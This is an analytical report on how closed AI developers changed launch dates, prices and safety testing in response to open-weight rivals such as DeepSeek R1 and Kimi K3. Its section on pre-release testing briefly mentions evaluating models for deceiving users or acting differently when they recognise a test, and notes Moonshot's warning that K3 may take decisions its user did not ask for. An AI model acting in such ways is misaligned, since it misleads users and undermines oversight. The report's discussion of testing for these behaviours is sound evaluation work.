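# How closed AI developers changed launches, prices and safety testing in response to open-weight rivals

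## Open and closed models, and the open releases that put pressure on closed developers

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can be closed or open. Developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open models publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Since the middle of 2024 the best open models have mostly stayed within a few months of the best closed ones. Closed developers have had to decide whether to launch sooner, charge less, give more away or publish models of their own. This pressure may also have shortened their safety testing.

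An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, so whoever has them has the main product of the training run. An open-weight release doesn't necessarily include the training data or code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

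A closed developer is a company that offers its main models only through its own apps and paid interfaces, without publishing the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the largest, though Google and OpenAI have also published smaller open-weight models.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) recounts that OpenAI published GPT-1 in full, released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and kept the weights secret from GPT-3 onwards. Some observers noted that the secrecy began just as the models became commercially valuable. Meta moved in the opposite direction, at first unintentionally. In February 2023 it offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta let anyone download Llama 2. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China followed with open models.

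### What closed developers sell, and what a download does to the price

Closed developers earn money from subscriptions to chat assistants and coding agents, and from metered use. Metered customers are mostly businesses and programmers whose software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API. They pay by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The list price is the posted rate in dollars per million tokens, written as input / output, where input is the text the customer sends and output is the text the model writes.

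OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. At those prices, a job with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 27 cents on o1-preview (15 for input and 12 for output) and about one cent on R1.

List prices can overstate or understate what customers pay. Developers give large discounts when a customer sends the same text again. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, charges $0.30 instead of $3.00 for repeated input to Kimi K3, and the company's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies. But "reasoning" models such as o1 and R1 write out long workings before they answer, and customers pay for the workings as output. The same job can therefore cost several times more on one model than on another with identical list prices.

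While the weights stay private, the developer decides who may sell the model and at what price. Once it publishes them, any company that owns or rents AI chips can offer the same model without having to recover training costs. These companies undercut one another until the price nears the cost of the hardware. That cost limits what anyone can charge for an open model, as Taboga argued in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A closed developer with a model of similar quality can charge more only if it offers something else that customers value.

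Kimi K3 offers a rough check on how much competition between hosts lowers prices. *Kimi K3*, a comparison page run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 11 providers selling the model. One of them, Morph, charges $2.50 / $14 against Moonshot's own $3 / $15. Another, Doubleword, matches Moonshot's price for immediate answers and charges half as much for jobs that can wait overnight. So competition has lowered the price, but not by much for customers who need immediate answers. The hardware is probably a large part of the reason. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), and Moonshot recommends running them on linked groups of 64 or more chips, so a host needs the equivalent of a small data centre. The licence also sets extra terms for hosts whose revenue from selling access to models passes $20 million.

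Model weights alone also don't provide everything a paid service does. Taboga lists what a paying customer gets besides the model: software that feeds it documents and lets it use tools, search, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract with someone to hold responsible. Moonshot ran short of chips within days of launching K3 and had to pause new subscriptions. Customers have also kept paying much more for closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones.

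Not all customers stayed with closed models. By July 2026 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, and Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved everything from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The four companies' traffic on OpenRouter still grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but their share fell because total traffic grew even faster. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, so their choices are a poor guide to what large firms on annual contracts do.

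### Five open releases

Open models appear almost weekly, and most put no pressure on closed developers. Five releases between July 2024 and July 2026 mattered most for what those developers did next.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, and R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview. DeepSeek V3 matters here mainly as the base model from which DeepSeek made R1 a few weeks later. The two releases of 2026 also have scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in reasoning, coding, knowledge and office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the index to compare K3 with its rivals the day after K3's launch.

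| Model and developer | Weights published | Standing against other models | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 71 days behind the closed frontier | About $170 million to train (outside estimate); hosts set their own prices |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Base model for R1 | $5.6 million for the training run (DeepSeek's figure) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days behind; close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science | $0.55 / $2.19 |
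| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | The Pro version scored 44 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, 13 points below Kimi K3 | $0.04 per Index task (Pro version) |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 (on sale from 16 July) | 95 days behind; 57 on the Intelligence Index, third overall | $3 / $15; $0.94 per Index task |

Llama 3.1 was the first of these to come close to the frontier, but Meta had spent on the scale of its closed rivals to build it. The two training figures in the table are not strictly comparable because DeepSeek's excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Later analyses also disputed DeepSeek's claims about cost, but its figure was far below the usual estimates for frontier models of the time.

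### R1 was a price shock, Kimi K3 a new supplier

R1 was also cheap to use. In January 2025, it cost about a twenty-seventh of the list price of o1-preview, another reasoning model, for both input and output, and customers could download it. The gap with general-purpose models was smaller. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about four and a half times as much as R1, and R1's long reasoning output would have reduced that advantage on real tasks. After R1's release, closed developers cut prices and released cheaper models.

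Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think much better of K3 and of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they consider capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, R1 mattered mainly because of what it led people to expect about prices, and open models became practical substitutes for the closed developers' most profitable products only in mid-2026.

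Moonshot also raised its price, from $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for K3. K3's output price was half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% of what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, the two models still ahead of K3. The Decoder compared K3's price to that of Western mid-range models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

Half price per token did not mean half price per job. K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to get through the Intelligence Index, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens alone come to nearly $2,000. Taboga sets out what the whole suite cost on each model:

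| Model | Weights | List price | Cost of the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

On these totals, K3 was 29% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis's own average per task shows a smaller gap of about 10%, $0.94 against $1.04. Both gaps are much smaller than the 50% gap in output prices, and far smaller than the gap for R1. K3 was also slow. On a set of long office assignments, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 took.

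Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the exception in the table. It is a closed model, somewhat weaker than K3, the leading open model, but it costs about a quarter as much to run. For a buyer who cared mostly about price, Grok 4.5 was the better choice.

Investors reacted differently to the two releases. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, lost 17% of its value in the days after investors noticed R1, but under 5% around K3's launch. Moonshot's Chinese competitors lost the most in July 2026. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell 35% and MiniMax fell 17%. In Taboga's reading, investors learned from R1 how cheaply a company could build AI, and from K3 that one more company could supply it at the going rate. Other events also moved markets in both periods, including earnings seasons and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the share prices illustrate this reading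 more than they prove it.

Very cheap open models also remained available. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents per task on the same index, about a twenty-sixth of what GPT-5.6 Sol cost, though it scored well below Sol. A later and smaller version, V4 Flash 0731, scored 50 at a list price of $0.14 / $0.27, and Willison thought it might be the best value of any model then available. By the summer of 2026, closed developers were competing with Kimi K3, which scored just below their best models, and with DeepSeek, which charged far less than they did.

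### What developers test before a release

Closed developers say they need time before a launch to test the model. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, to break into computer networks, or to carry out long projects unsupervised. They test the safeguards, largely by having people try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. They also study its behaviour, for example whether it deceives users or acts differently when it seems to recognise a test. The developer's own staff do most of this work. For some models, external evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, get access before the release, sometimes to a checkpoint, a version saved before training has finished. The developer then publishes its results in a system card, which also describes the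 model's risks and safeguards. The time all this takes varies greatly between releases.

Problems missed in testing are harder to fix in an open-weight model. A closed developer can change the model on its servers or withdraw it after launch. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, and critics quoted by Björkegren point out that users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Open developers vary in what they disclose. Moonshot's launch post for K3 included a long list of benchmark results and a warning that the model may take decisions its user did not ask for, but no results from safety tests. Three months later, Moonshot took at least one precaution with the successor, K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

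### How far behind open models are now

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model as of early December 2026. When it went on sale on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that no open model had ever ranked so high relative to frontier models. He also noted its price of $2 / $10, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

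On Raschka's scale, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public releases, so the real gap between the laboratories is greater if closed developers hold stronger unreleased models.

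Averages over a longer period are somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026 on its own capability index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Practical work reveals weaknesses that an average can hide. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even where the instructions were clear. They also estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 the best open model in October. They warn that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests.

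## What counts as a response to an open release

A closed developer's action counts as a response to an open release if the developer would not otherwise have taken it, or would have taken it at a different time, at a different price or for different customers. Judging this means comparing the action with the developer's own plan, which outsiders rarely know. They usually know only that the developer launched something soon after an open model came out.

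An outside observer can't tell from the launch date alone whether a closed developer was responding to an open release. Suppose the developer launches a model on 10 March, two days after a strong open release. The launch was a response if the developer had planned it for 25 March and moved it forward, but not if the developer had always planned to launch on 10 March, or had aimed for 1 March and was delayed by a fault found in testing.

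Some responses are not publicly visible, such as when a developer drops a planned price rise because of an open rival and leaves its prices unchanged. A developer can also respond before an open release that it expects. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it put the model on sale, so a competitor could respond to the model before the open release.

Competition is seldom the only cause of a decision. Suppose a developer moves a launch forward when one open and one closed rival model appear in the same week. It has responded to the open model only if it would have kept its original date had the closed one appeared alone. This test is strict, but a looser one, such as whether the developer was worried about open models, would count almost everything closed developers have done since 2024 as a response.

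### Admissions, leaks and dates

The best evidence is the company's own statement, because the company knows its plan. An executive who admits that a rival made the company launch early is probably telling the truth, since customers and regulators want to hear that the company took all the time it needed. A denial is weaker evidence because a company benefits from seeming unhurried whether or not it hurried. Denials can also be narrow, so their exact wording matters.

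Even a frank statement may not give the launch date a company originally planned. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, and that the product still had many problems at the time. This gives only a rough idea of what Google would otherwise have done.

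News reporting based on inside sources is the next best evidence. Journalists may have seen a memo or spoken to employees who knew the schedule, and they can sometimes supply the originally planned date. But the sources are usually anonymous, may know only part of the plan and may have their own reasons for talking. Many articles can also rely on the same leak, so the number of newsrooms with their own sources matters more than the number of articles.

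The weakest evidence is timing alone, where a closed developer acted soon after an open release and nothing else connects the two events. When Claude Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 within days of K3's launch, some commentators guessed that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga found the timing consistent with that guess but found no public evidence to confirm it.

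### How often a strong model comes out anyway

A closed developer's action after an open release would be better evidence of a response if strong releases were rare. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a weekly panel of the model versions sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026 to measure how fast a model loses its share of revenue after launch. The panel also shows how often new models arrive.

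OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens that each model handles. The researchers reconstructed most of the weekly history from 437 copies of its rankings saved by the Internet Archive, and took the last 22 weeks from OpenRouter's data service. They then matched the models to test scores, list prices and release dates from Artificial Analysis. They treated each version as a separate unit. A version is one fixed set of weights sold under one name and price, so an updated model counts as a new version even if it keeps the family name. The panel covers 358 versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks.

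Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times, so scores from 2024 and 2026 can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore built their own capability scale. Their statistical method estimates how well each test separates strong models from weak ones, and links older tests to newer ones using models that took both.

At least one version in the top quarter for capability arrived in 24% of weeks. The overall average was 0.54 such versions a week, so the weeks with any averaged more than two. Strong releases come in bunches, probably in part because developers often publish several sizes of a model together.

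Zhang and colleagues also followed one flagship from each of four developers. They chose the version with the highest peak revenue share among those on sale for at least 40 weeks. They then counted comparable releases by other developers, meaning any version that scored at least about 78% as high as the flagship.

| Flagship | Comparable releases by rivals | Equal or better releases by its own developer |
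|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 74 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 68 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek, open-weight) | 63 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 48 | 7 |

That is more than one comparable rival release every two weeks. The standard for comparison stays at the flagship's level while other models improve, so many of the later releases were unremarkable when they appeared. The counts therefore overstate how often these companies faced a serious new threat. But they show that almost anything OpenAI did while GPT-4o was on sale came shortly after a rival's launch.

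The 24% figure gives a rough estimate of how often two launches will fall close together by luck. Assume that every week has the same 24% chance of a top-quartile release, whatever happened in the weeks before. The chance that a week has none is then 76%, and the chance of at least one is:

- in a two-week span, 1 − 0.76² = 42%
- in a four-week span, 1 − 0.76⁴ = 67%

Even if developers never reacted to one another, a top-quartile release would fall in the two weeks before a randomly chosen launch 42% of the time. By chance alone, a strong launch would also follow about two of the five open releases from Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3 within two weeks, and about three within four weeks.

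These figures count open and closed releases together, including the developer's own, so the chance that a launch follows a strong open release is lower. The formula also assumes that weeks are independent, which is doubtful. If busy weeks cluster, an average two-week span is more likely to be empty than the formula implies. But a launch is more likely to fall in a busy stretch, so its two-week span may include another release more than 42% of the time.

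People looking for responses can also choose among several companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and several kinds of action, such as launches, price cuts, free access and new open-weight models. Every extra option makes a coincidence more likely. Even if a launch by one particular company within two weeks of an open release would be fairly surprising, it would not be surprising for at least one closed developer to take one of these actions in that time.

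Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem measuring how much a rival's release hurts an older model. The older model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable release, but it also fell by about 21% in the few four-week windows with no such release nearby. If they had only compared shares before and after each release, they would have attributed to it a decline that was happening anyway. Instead, they tracked which models gained the share that the older ones lost. No similar method is available for launch decisions, because the panel records when versions were released but not when their developers had planned to release them.

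Launches in the panel may cluster more than they would by chance. In the 116 weeks to May 2026, Anthropic released 8 of the 30 versions that ranked in the top tenth when they appeared, and those eight came a median of one week after a rival's. If the other 22 had been scattered at random over the same period, the typical gap would have been between three and four weeks. But eight launches are too few to prove much, and the rivals include closed developers.

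The panel leaves out products sold only through a developer's own app. That is a bigger problem for counting releases than how easily OpenRouter's customers switch models, which matters little here. In the most recent months, OpenRouter's data service listed only the 50 most-used models each day, so the panel may also miss some minor releases.

### Other explanations to check

When a closed developer makes a change after an open release, the most obvious alternative explanation is a launch by a closed competitor. Closed developers compete for many of the same customers, and a closed model may be a stronger threat than the open one. When Kimi K3 came out, for example, two closed models still ranked above it.

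Serving costs also fall over time as developers learn to run models on fewer chips, and developers would probably pass on some of the saving even without an open rival. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, so it is not unusual for a cheaper model to appear soon after an open release. A sudden cut to roughly the open rival's price would be better evidence of a response.

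Sometimes the developer had already announced its launch schedule, as OpenAI had for o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1. In these cases the open release didn't cause the launch itself, but the developer may still have changed the exact date, the price or the limits on free use in response.

Companies also time launches with investors in mind. A developer preparing to sell shares wants a strong new product and rising user numbers, whatever its rivals are doing. A government may also ask a developer to hold a model back or restrict who can use it. If the model launches when that request lapses, the date may have little to do with competition. Some dates move for practical reasons, such as the development problems and shortages of server capacity that Okemwa mentions in *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*.

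Several of these can be true at once, which makes it hard to say how much of a decision belongs to an open rival.

### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

The reporting on OpenAI's "code red" is an example of good evidence of a response, although the rival in this case was closed. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

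The technology site The Information broke the story, and Fortune (2025) also credits the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Altman also put other projects on hold, which PPC Land lists as advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. According to Goldman, the memo promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

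OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Readers can easily confuse the claim that OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT because of Google with the separate claim that it launched GPT-5.2 early.

The evidence that OpenAI shifted resources is very good. More than one newsroom reported the memo, and OpenAI then publicly confirmed the code red. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, saying that the company had put more resources into ChatGPT. Altman linked the code red to Google. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports him saying that Gemini 3 had done less harm than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January. The postponed projects also show roughly what OpenAI would otherwise have worked on.

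The evidence for an early launch is weaker. Okemwa quotes a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that some employees reportedly asked for a delay so they could improve the model.

OpenAI disputed this. Simo said that the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who led the team that handled the later stages of training, told reporters that OpenAI had planned the release for a long time, according to VentureBeat. Other companies had been trying the model for "several weeks", so Kahn concludes that OpenAI had finished it before Altman declared the code red.

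All of that can be true even if OpenAI moved the date. A company can hold a finished model for a few weeks or release it at once, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after "code red" Google threat alert* points out that the timing is a strategic decision. Simo's denial also covered only the code red, and Gemini 3 had been putting pressure on OpenAI for about two weeks before that. But Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) records a broader denial, in which executives said it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 at all, for the same reason that the work had taken many months.

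The Verge was probably right that OpenAI brought the GPT-5.2 launch forward. It gave a specific date before the launch and missed by only two days, so its source seems to have known the schedule. But the change was small, at most 20 days if OpenAI had originally planned to launch later in December.

The release dates alone would have been weak evidence of a response. GPT-5.2 came out about three weeks after Gemini 3, and by the calculation above, a three-week span contains a top-quartile release 56% of the time. Someone looking only at the dates could just as easily have credited the launch to an open-weight model published that autumn.

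## Launches brought forward

The best-documented claim that an open release made a closed developer launch early concerns OpenAI's o3-mini, a small and fairly cheap reasoning model. OpenAI was preparing to launch it in January 2025 when DeepSeek published R1, and launched it eleven days later. Wired reported that OpenAI had moved the date forward because of R1, while OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule.

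### o3-mini, day by day

OpenAI previewed o3-mini and a larger model, o3, on 20 December 2024. Outside researchers were to test both models for safety before release. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI expected to release o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that". Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* quotes Altman as saying "around the end of January", which could include the first few days of February.

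On 17 January, Altman thanked the outside testers in a post on X, which Windows Central (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had "finalized a version" and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks", or around 31 January.

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January, but the alarm took several days to build. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, and by the 27th DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Meanwhile, Altman kept giving out details of o3-mini, saying on 23 January that free users would get it too. On 26 January he promised Plus subscribers 100 queries a day, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, when is ChatGPT o3-mini coming out?* (2025).

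Altman first responded publicly to R1 on the night of Monday 27 January. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes his post, in which he praised what R1 could do for its price, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor", and said "we will pull up some releases."

On Thursday 30 January, BGR guessed from OpenAI's public statements and launch rumours on social media that o3-mini would arrive that day or the next. It thought R1 had not affected the schedule. OpenAI released o3-mini on Friday 31 January. Plus subscribers got 150 queries a day instead of the 100 that Altman had promised the previous Sunday, so OpenAI changed its plans in the final week, though not necessarily the launch date.

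### When o3-mini would have come out without R1

OpenAI had a final version of o3-mini three days before DeepSeek published R1. R1 could therefore have affected only the last stage of preparation, which Altman already expected to take about two weeks.

The 31 January launch also fits everything OpenAI had said in advance. It met the "by the end of January" deadline on the last possible day and came exactly two weeks after Altman's post. *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, described the timing as expected for this reason. R1 could have brought the launch forward only if OpenAI had privately planned a later date.

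Wired reported on launch day that OpenAI had brought forward the release of o3-mini in response to R1. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) summarises the article and repeats this claim, but mentions no original date. That makes it weaker evidence than The Verge's report about GPT-5.2. Still, Wired also cited sources on problems inside OpenAI's development process, so its reporters probably knew people who could have seen the schedule.

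OpenAI said it released o3-mini on its original schedule, according to The Batch (2025), a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This denial is more credible than most because Altman had made the schedule public before R1 came out.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's public dates were loose enough to allow a launch in the first week of February, and OpenAI may have been planning one. Or the work may have slipped after 17 January, and R1 may have led OpenAI to meet a date it would otherwise have missed. In either case, the launch would have been earlier than the internal plan Wired's sources knew about, but still on the schedule OpenAI announced in December.

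Without R1, OpenAI would probably have launched o3-mini between 31 January and about 7 February, so R1 brought the launch forward by a week at most, and perhaps not at all. This estimate assumes that Altman's forecast of a "couple of weeks" was honest and that no serious problem came up afterwards.

### What became of "we will pull up some releases"

Altman's promise is the clearest public statement by a closed developer that it would change its launch dates because of an open model. But it was only a statement of intention, and he didn't say which products he meant. He also wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap, as TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* reports.

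He also had a reason to exaggerate, unlike most executives who admit to hurrying a launch. He wrote on the day R1 sent technology shares down, and Bloomberg reported the same week that OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion. Investors would have wanted to hear that OpenAI could respond quickly.

His promise can be checked against what OpenAI released over the following months:

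| Product | What OpenAI had said about timing | Release |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | By the end of January | 31 January 2025 |
| Deep research | No known public date | 2 February |
| GPT-4.5 | On the public roadmap in February | 27 February |
| o3 | December: shortly after o3-mini. February: no separate release. 4 April: in a couple of weeks | 16 April |
| GPT-5 | 4 April: in a few months, later than planned | August |

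None of these products clearly came out before a date OpenAI had announced. The best candidate for an accelerated release is deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated 2 February, six days after Altman's promise. Techzine connected the tool with the promise, but it inferred the link from the order of events and didn't cite anyone who knew OpenAI's plan. Without an earlier schedule for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI moved the launch.

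OpenAI may also have timed deep research to coincide with Altman's trip to Japan. It announced the tool in Tokyo, where it was already 3 February. Dawn's *OpenAI announces new ‘deep research’ tool for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Altman was there to promote a joint venture with the investor SoftBank, and was due to meet the Japanese prime minister with SoftBank's founder. People usually arrange such meetings well ahead, and OpenAI may simply have wanted something new to show. SoftBank was also discussing a large investment in OpenAI at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*.

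The full o3 came out later than OpenAI had first said. Soon after o3-mini's launch, Altman said in a Reddit Q&A that o3 would arrive in "more than a few weeks, [but] less than a few months", as quoted in Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. This was already later than the "shortly after" given in December. In February he dropped the separate release and said that GPT-5 would include o3's abilities.

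On 4 April he reversed that decision, saying that OpenAI would release o3 along with a smaller model called o4-mini, and that GPT-5 would take a few more months. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. This was later than the December plan but earlier than the February plan, under which customers would have had to wait for GPT-5 to use o3's abilities. o3 therefore counts as a launch brought forward only when compared with the February plan.

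Altman's explanation in April was about engineering and computing capacity. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes him saying that OpenAI could make GPT-5 "much better than we originally thought". He added that combining everything in one model was harder than expected and that OpenAI wanted enough capacity to meet demand. He said there were "a bunch of reasons", so this may not be the full list, but his post didn't mention DeepSeek or any other rival. According to The Decoder, he also said o3 had improved a good deal since the preview.

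Some people suspected that R1 had delayed o3. TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* mentions speculation that OpenAI withdrew the separate release of o3 in February partly because of DeepSeek, and partly because its latest models weren't a big enough advance on one another. The idea is reasonable, since R1 was a cheap open model close to o1 and OpenAI may have felt it needed something more impressive than o3 alone. But nobody with knowledge of the decision has confirmed it.

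Within a week of R1's release, Altman promised to bring launches forward, but the public dates show that R1 didn't make OpenAI's larger models arrive ahead of schedule. He could deliver early only what was nearly finished, and o3 and GPT-5 evidently weren't. OpenAI may still have kept the promise by speeding up products that it had never announced.

### Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash

The launches of July 2026 are harder to judge, because neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have announced a date beforehand. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, and Opus 5 went to the top of the Intelligence Index. Google released new models in the same period, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Taboga describes as unusually fast and efficient for such a capable model.

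Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in response to K3, because eight days is far too short to train and test a frontier model. At most, Anthropic changed the release date or terms of sale of a model that was already ready or nearly ready. There is no sign of a late change in the price, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had a motive to release Opus 5 quickly. K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on the index and cost 35% less to run on it, so customers paying for Opus 4.8 had a reason to consider switching. Opus 5 offered them much better performance at the same price. But Anthropic didn't need Opus 5 to overtake K3 on the index, because its Claude Fable 5 already scored higher than K3.

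The press quickly connected Opus 5 with Chinese competition. 李's article *中国模型加速AI明星“内卷”，Anthropic上新Claude Opus 5*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, presented it as part of a price war driven by cheap Chinese models and by businesses rethinking their AI spending. The article also mentioned commentary that OpenAI and Meta were hurrying out more cost-efficient models. This plausibly explains why Anthropic wanted a cheaper model near Fable 5's level in 2026, but not why the model came out on 24 July rather than, say, two weeks later.

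### Do laboratories hold finished models in reserve?

Every finished model waits for some time before its launch. OpenAI finalised o3-mini two weeks before releasing it and used that time to prepare the release. Taboga discusses a stronger conjecture, that a laboratory holds back a model it could already sell until a rival forces it to launch. This fits the timing of Opus 5, but no public evidence supports it.

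Zhang and colleagues measured a 71% yearly fall in the price of a given capability, which is about 10% a month if the fall is steady (0.29 to the power of one-twelfth is roughly 0.90). A laboratory that held back a finished model for three months would then launch it when buyers pay about 27% less for the same capability. It would also lose three months of sales, and a rival might launch something better in the meantime. A wait of two or three weeks would cost much less.

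A company in Anthropic's position could still have had a good reason to wait. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Fable 5 at half the price, so each customer who switched would probably bring in less money. While no rival offered similar quality for less, Anthropic could have gained by delaying Opus 5. Once K3 went on sale, some Fable 5 customers might have left anyway, and Anthropic would have been better off moving them to a cheaper Claude than losing them to Moonshot. This would explain both a delay and a sudden launch. But it is only an argument about incentives, and nobody has produced a memo, a planned date or an employee's account showing that Anthropic reasoned this way.

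Anthropic's own pace is a simpler explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, reports that the company was launching something every couple of weeks on average. If Anthropic had scattered four launches at random over 61 days, the chance that all four would miss a particular eight-day span would be (53/61)⁴, or 57%, so the chance that at least one would fall inside it would be 43%. Without Opus 5, whose timing is what needs explaining, there are three launches and the chance is 34%.

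If Anthropic was instead certain to release something within eight days of a model like K3, the timing would be about three times as likely as under the 34% estimate. Someone who put the chance of a response at 20% before looking at the dates should raise it to about 42%, or by less if Anthropic might have taken longer to respond. The calculation is rough because companies don't launch at random. Anthropic also sometimes launches two models together, which leaves fewer separate dates and makes a coincidence less likely than these figures suggest.

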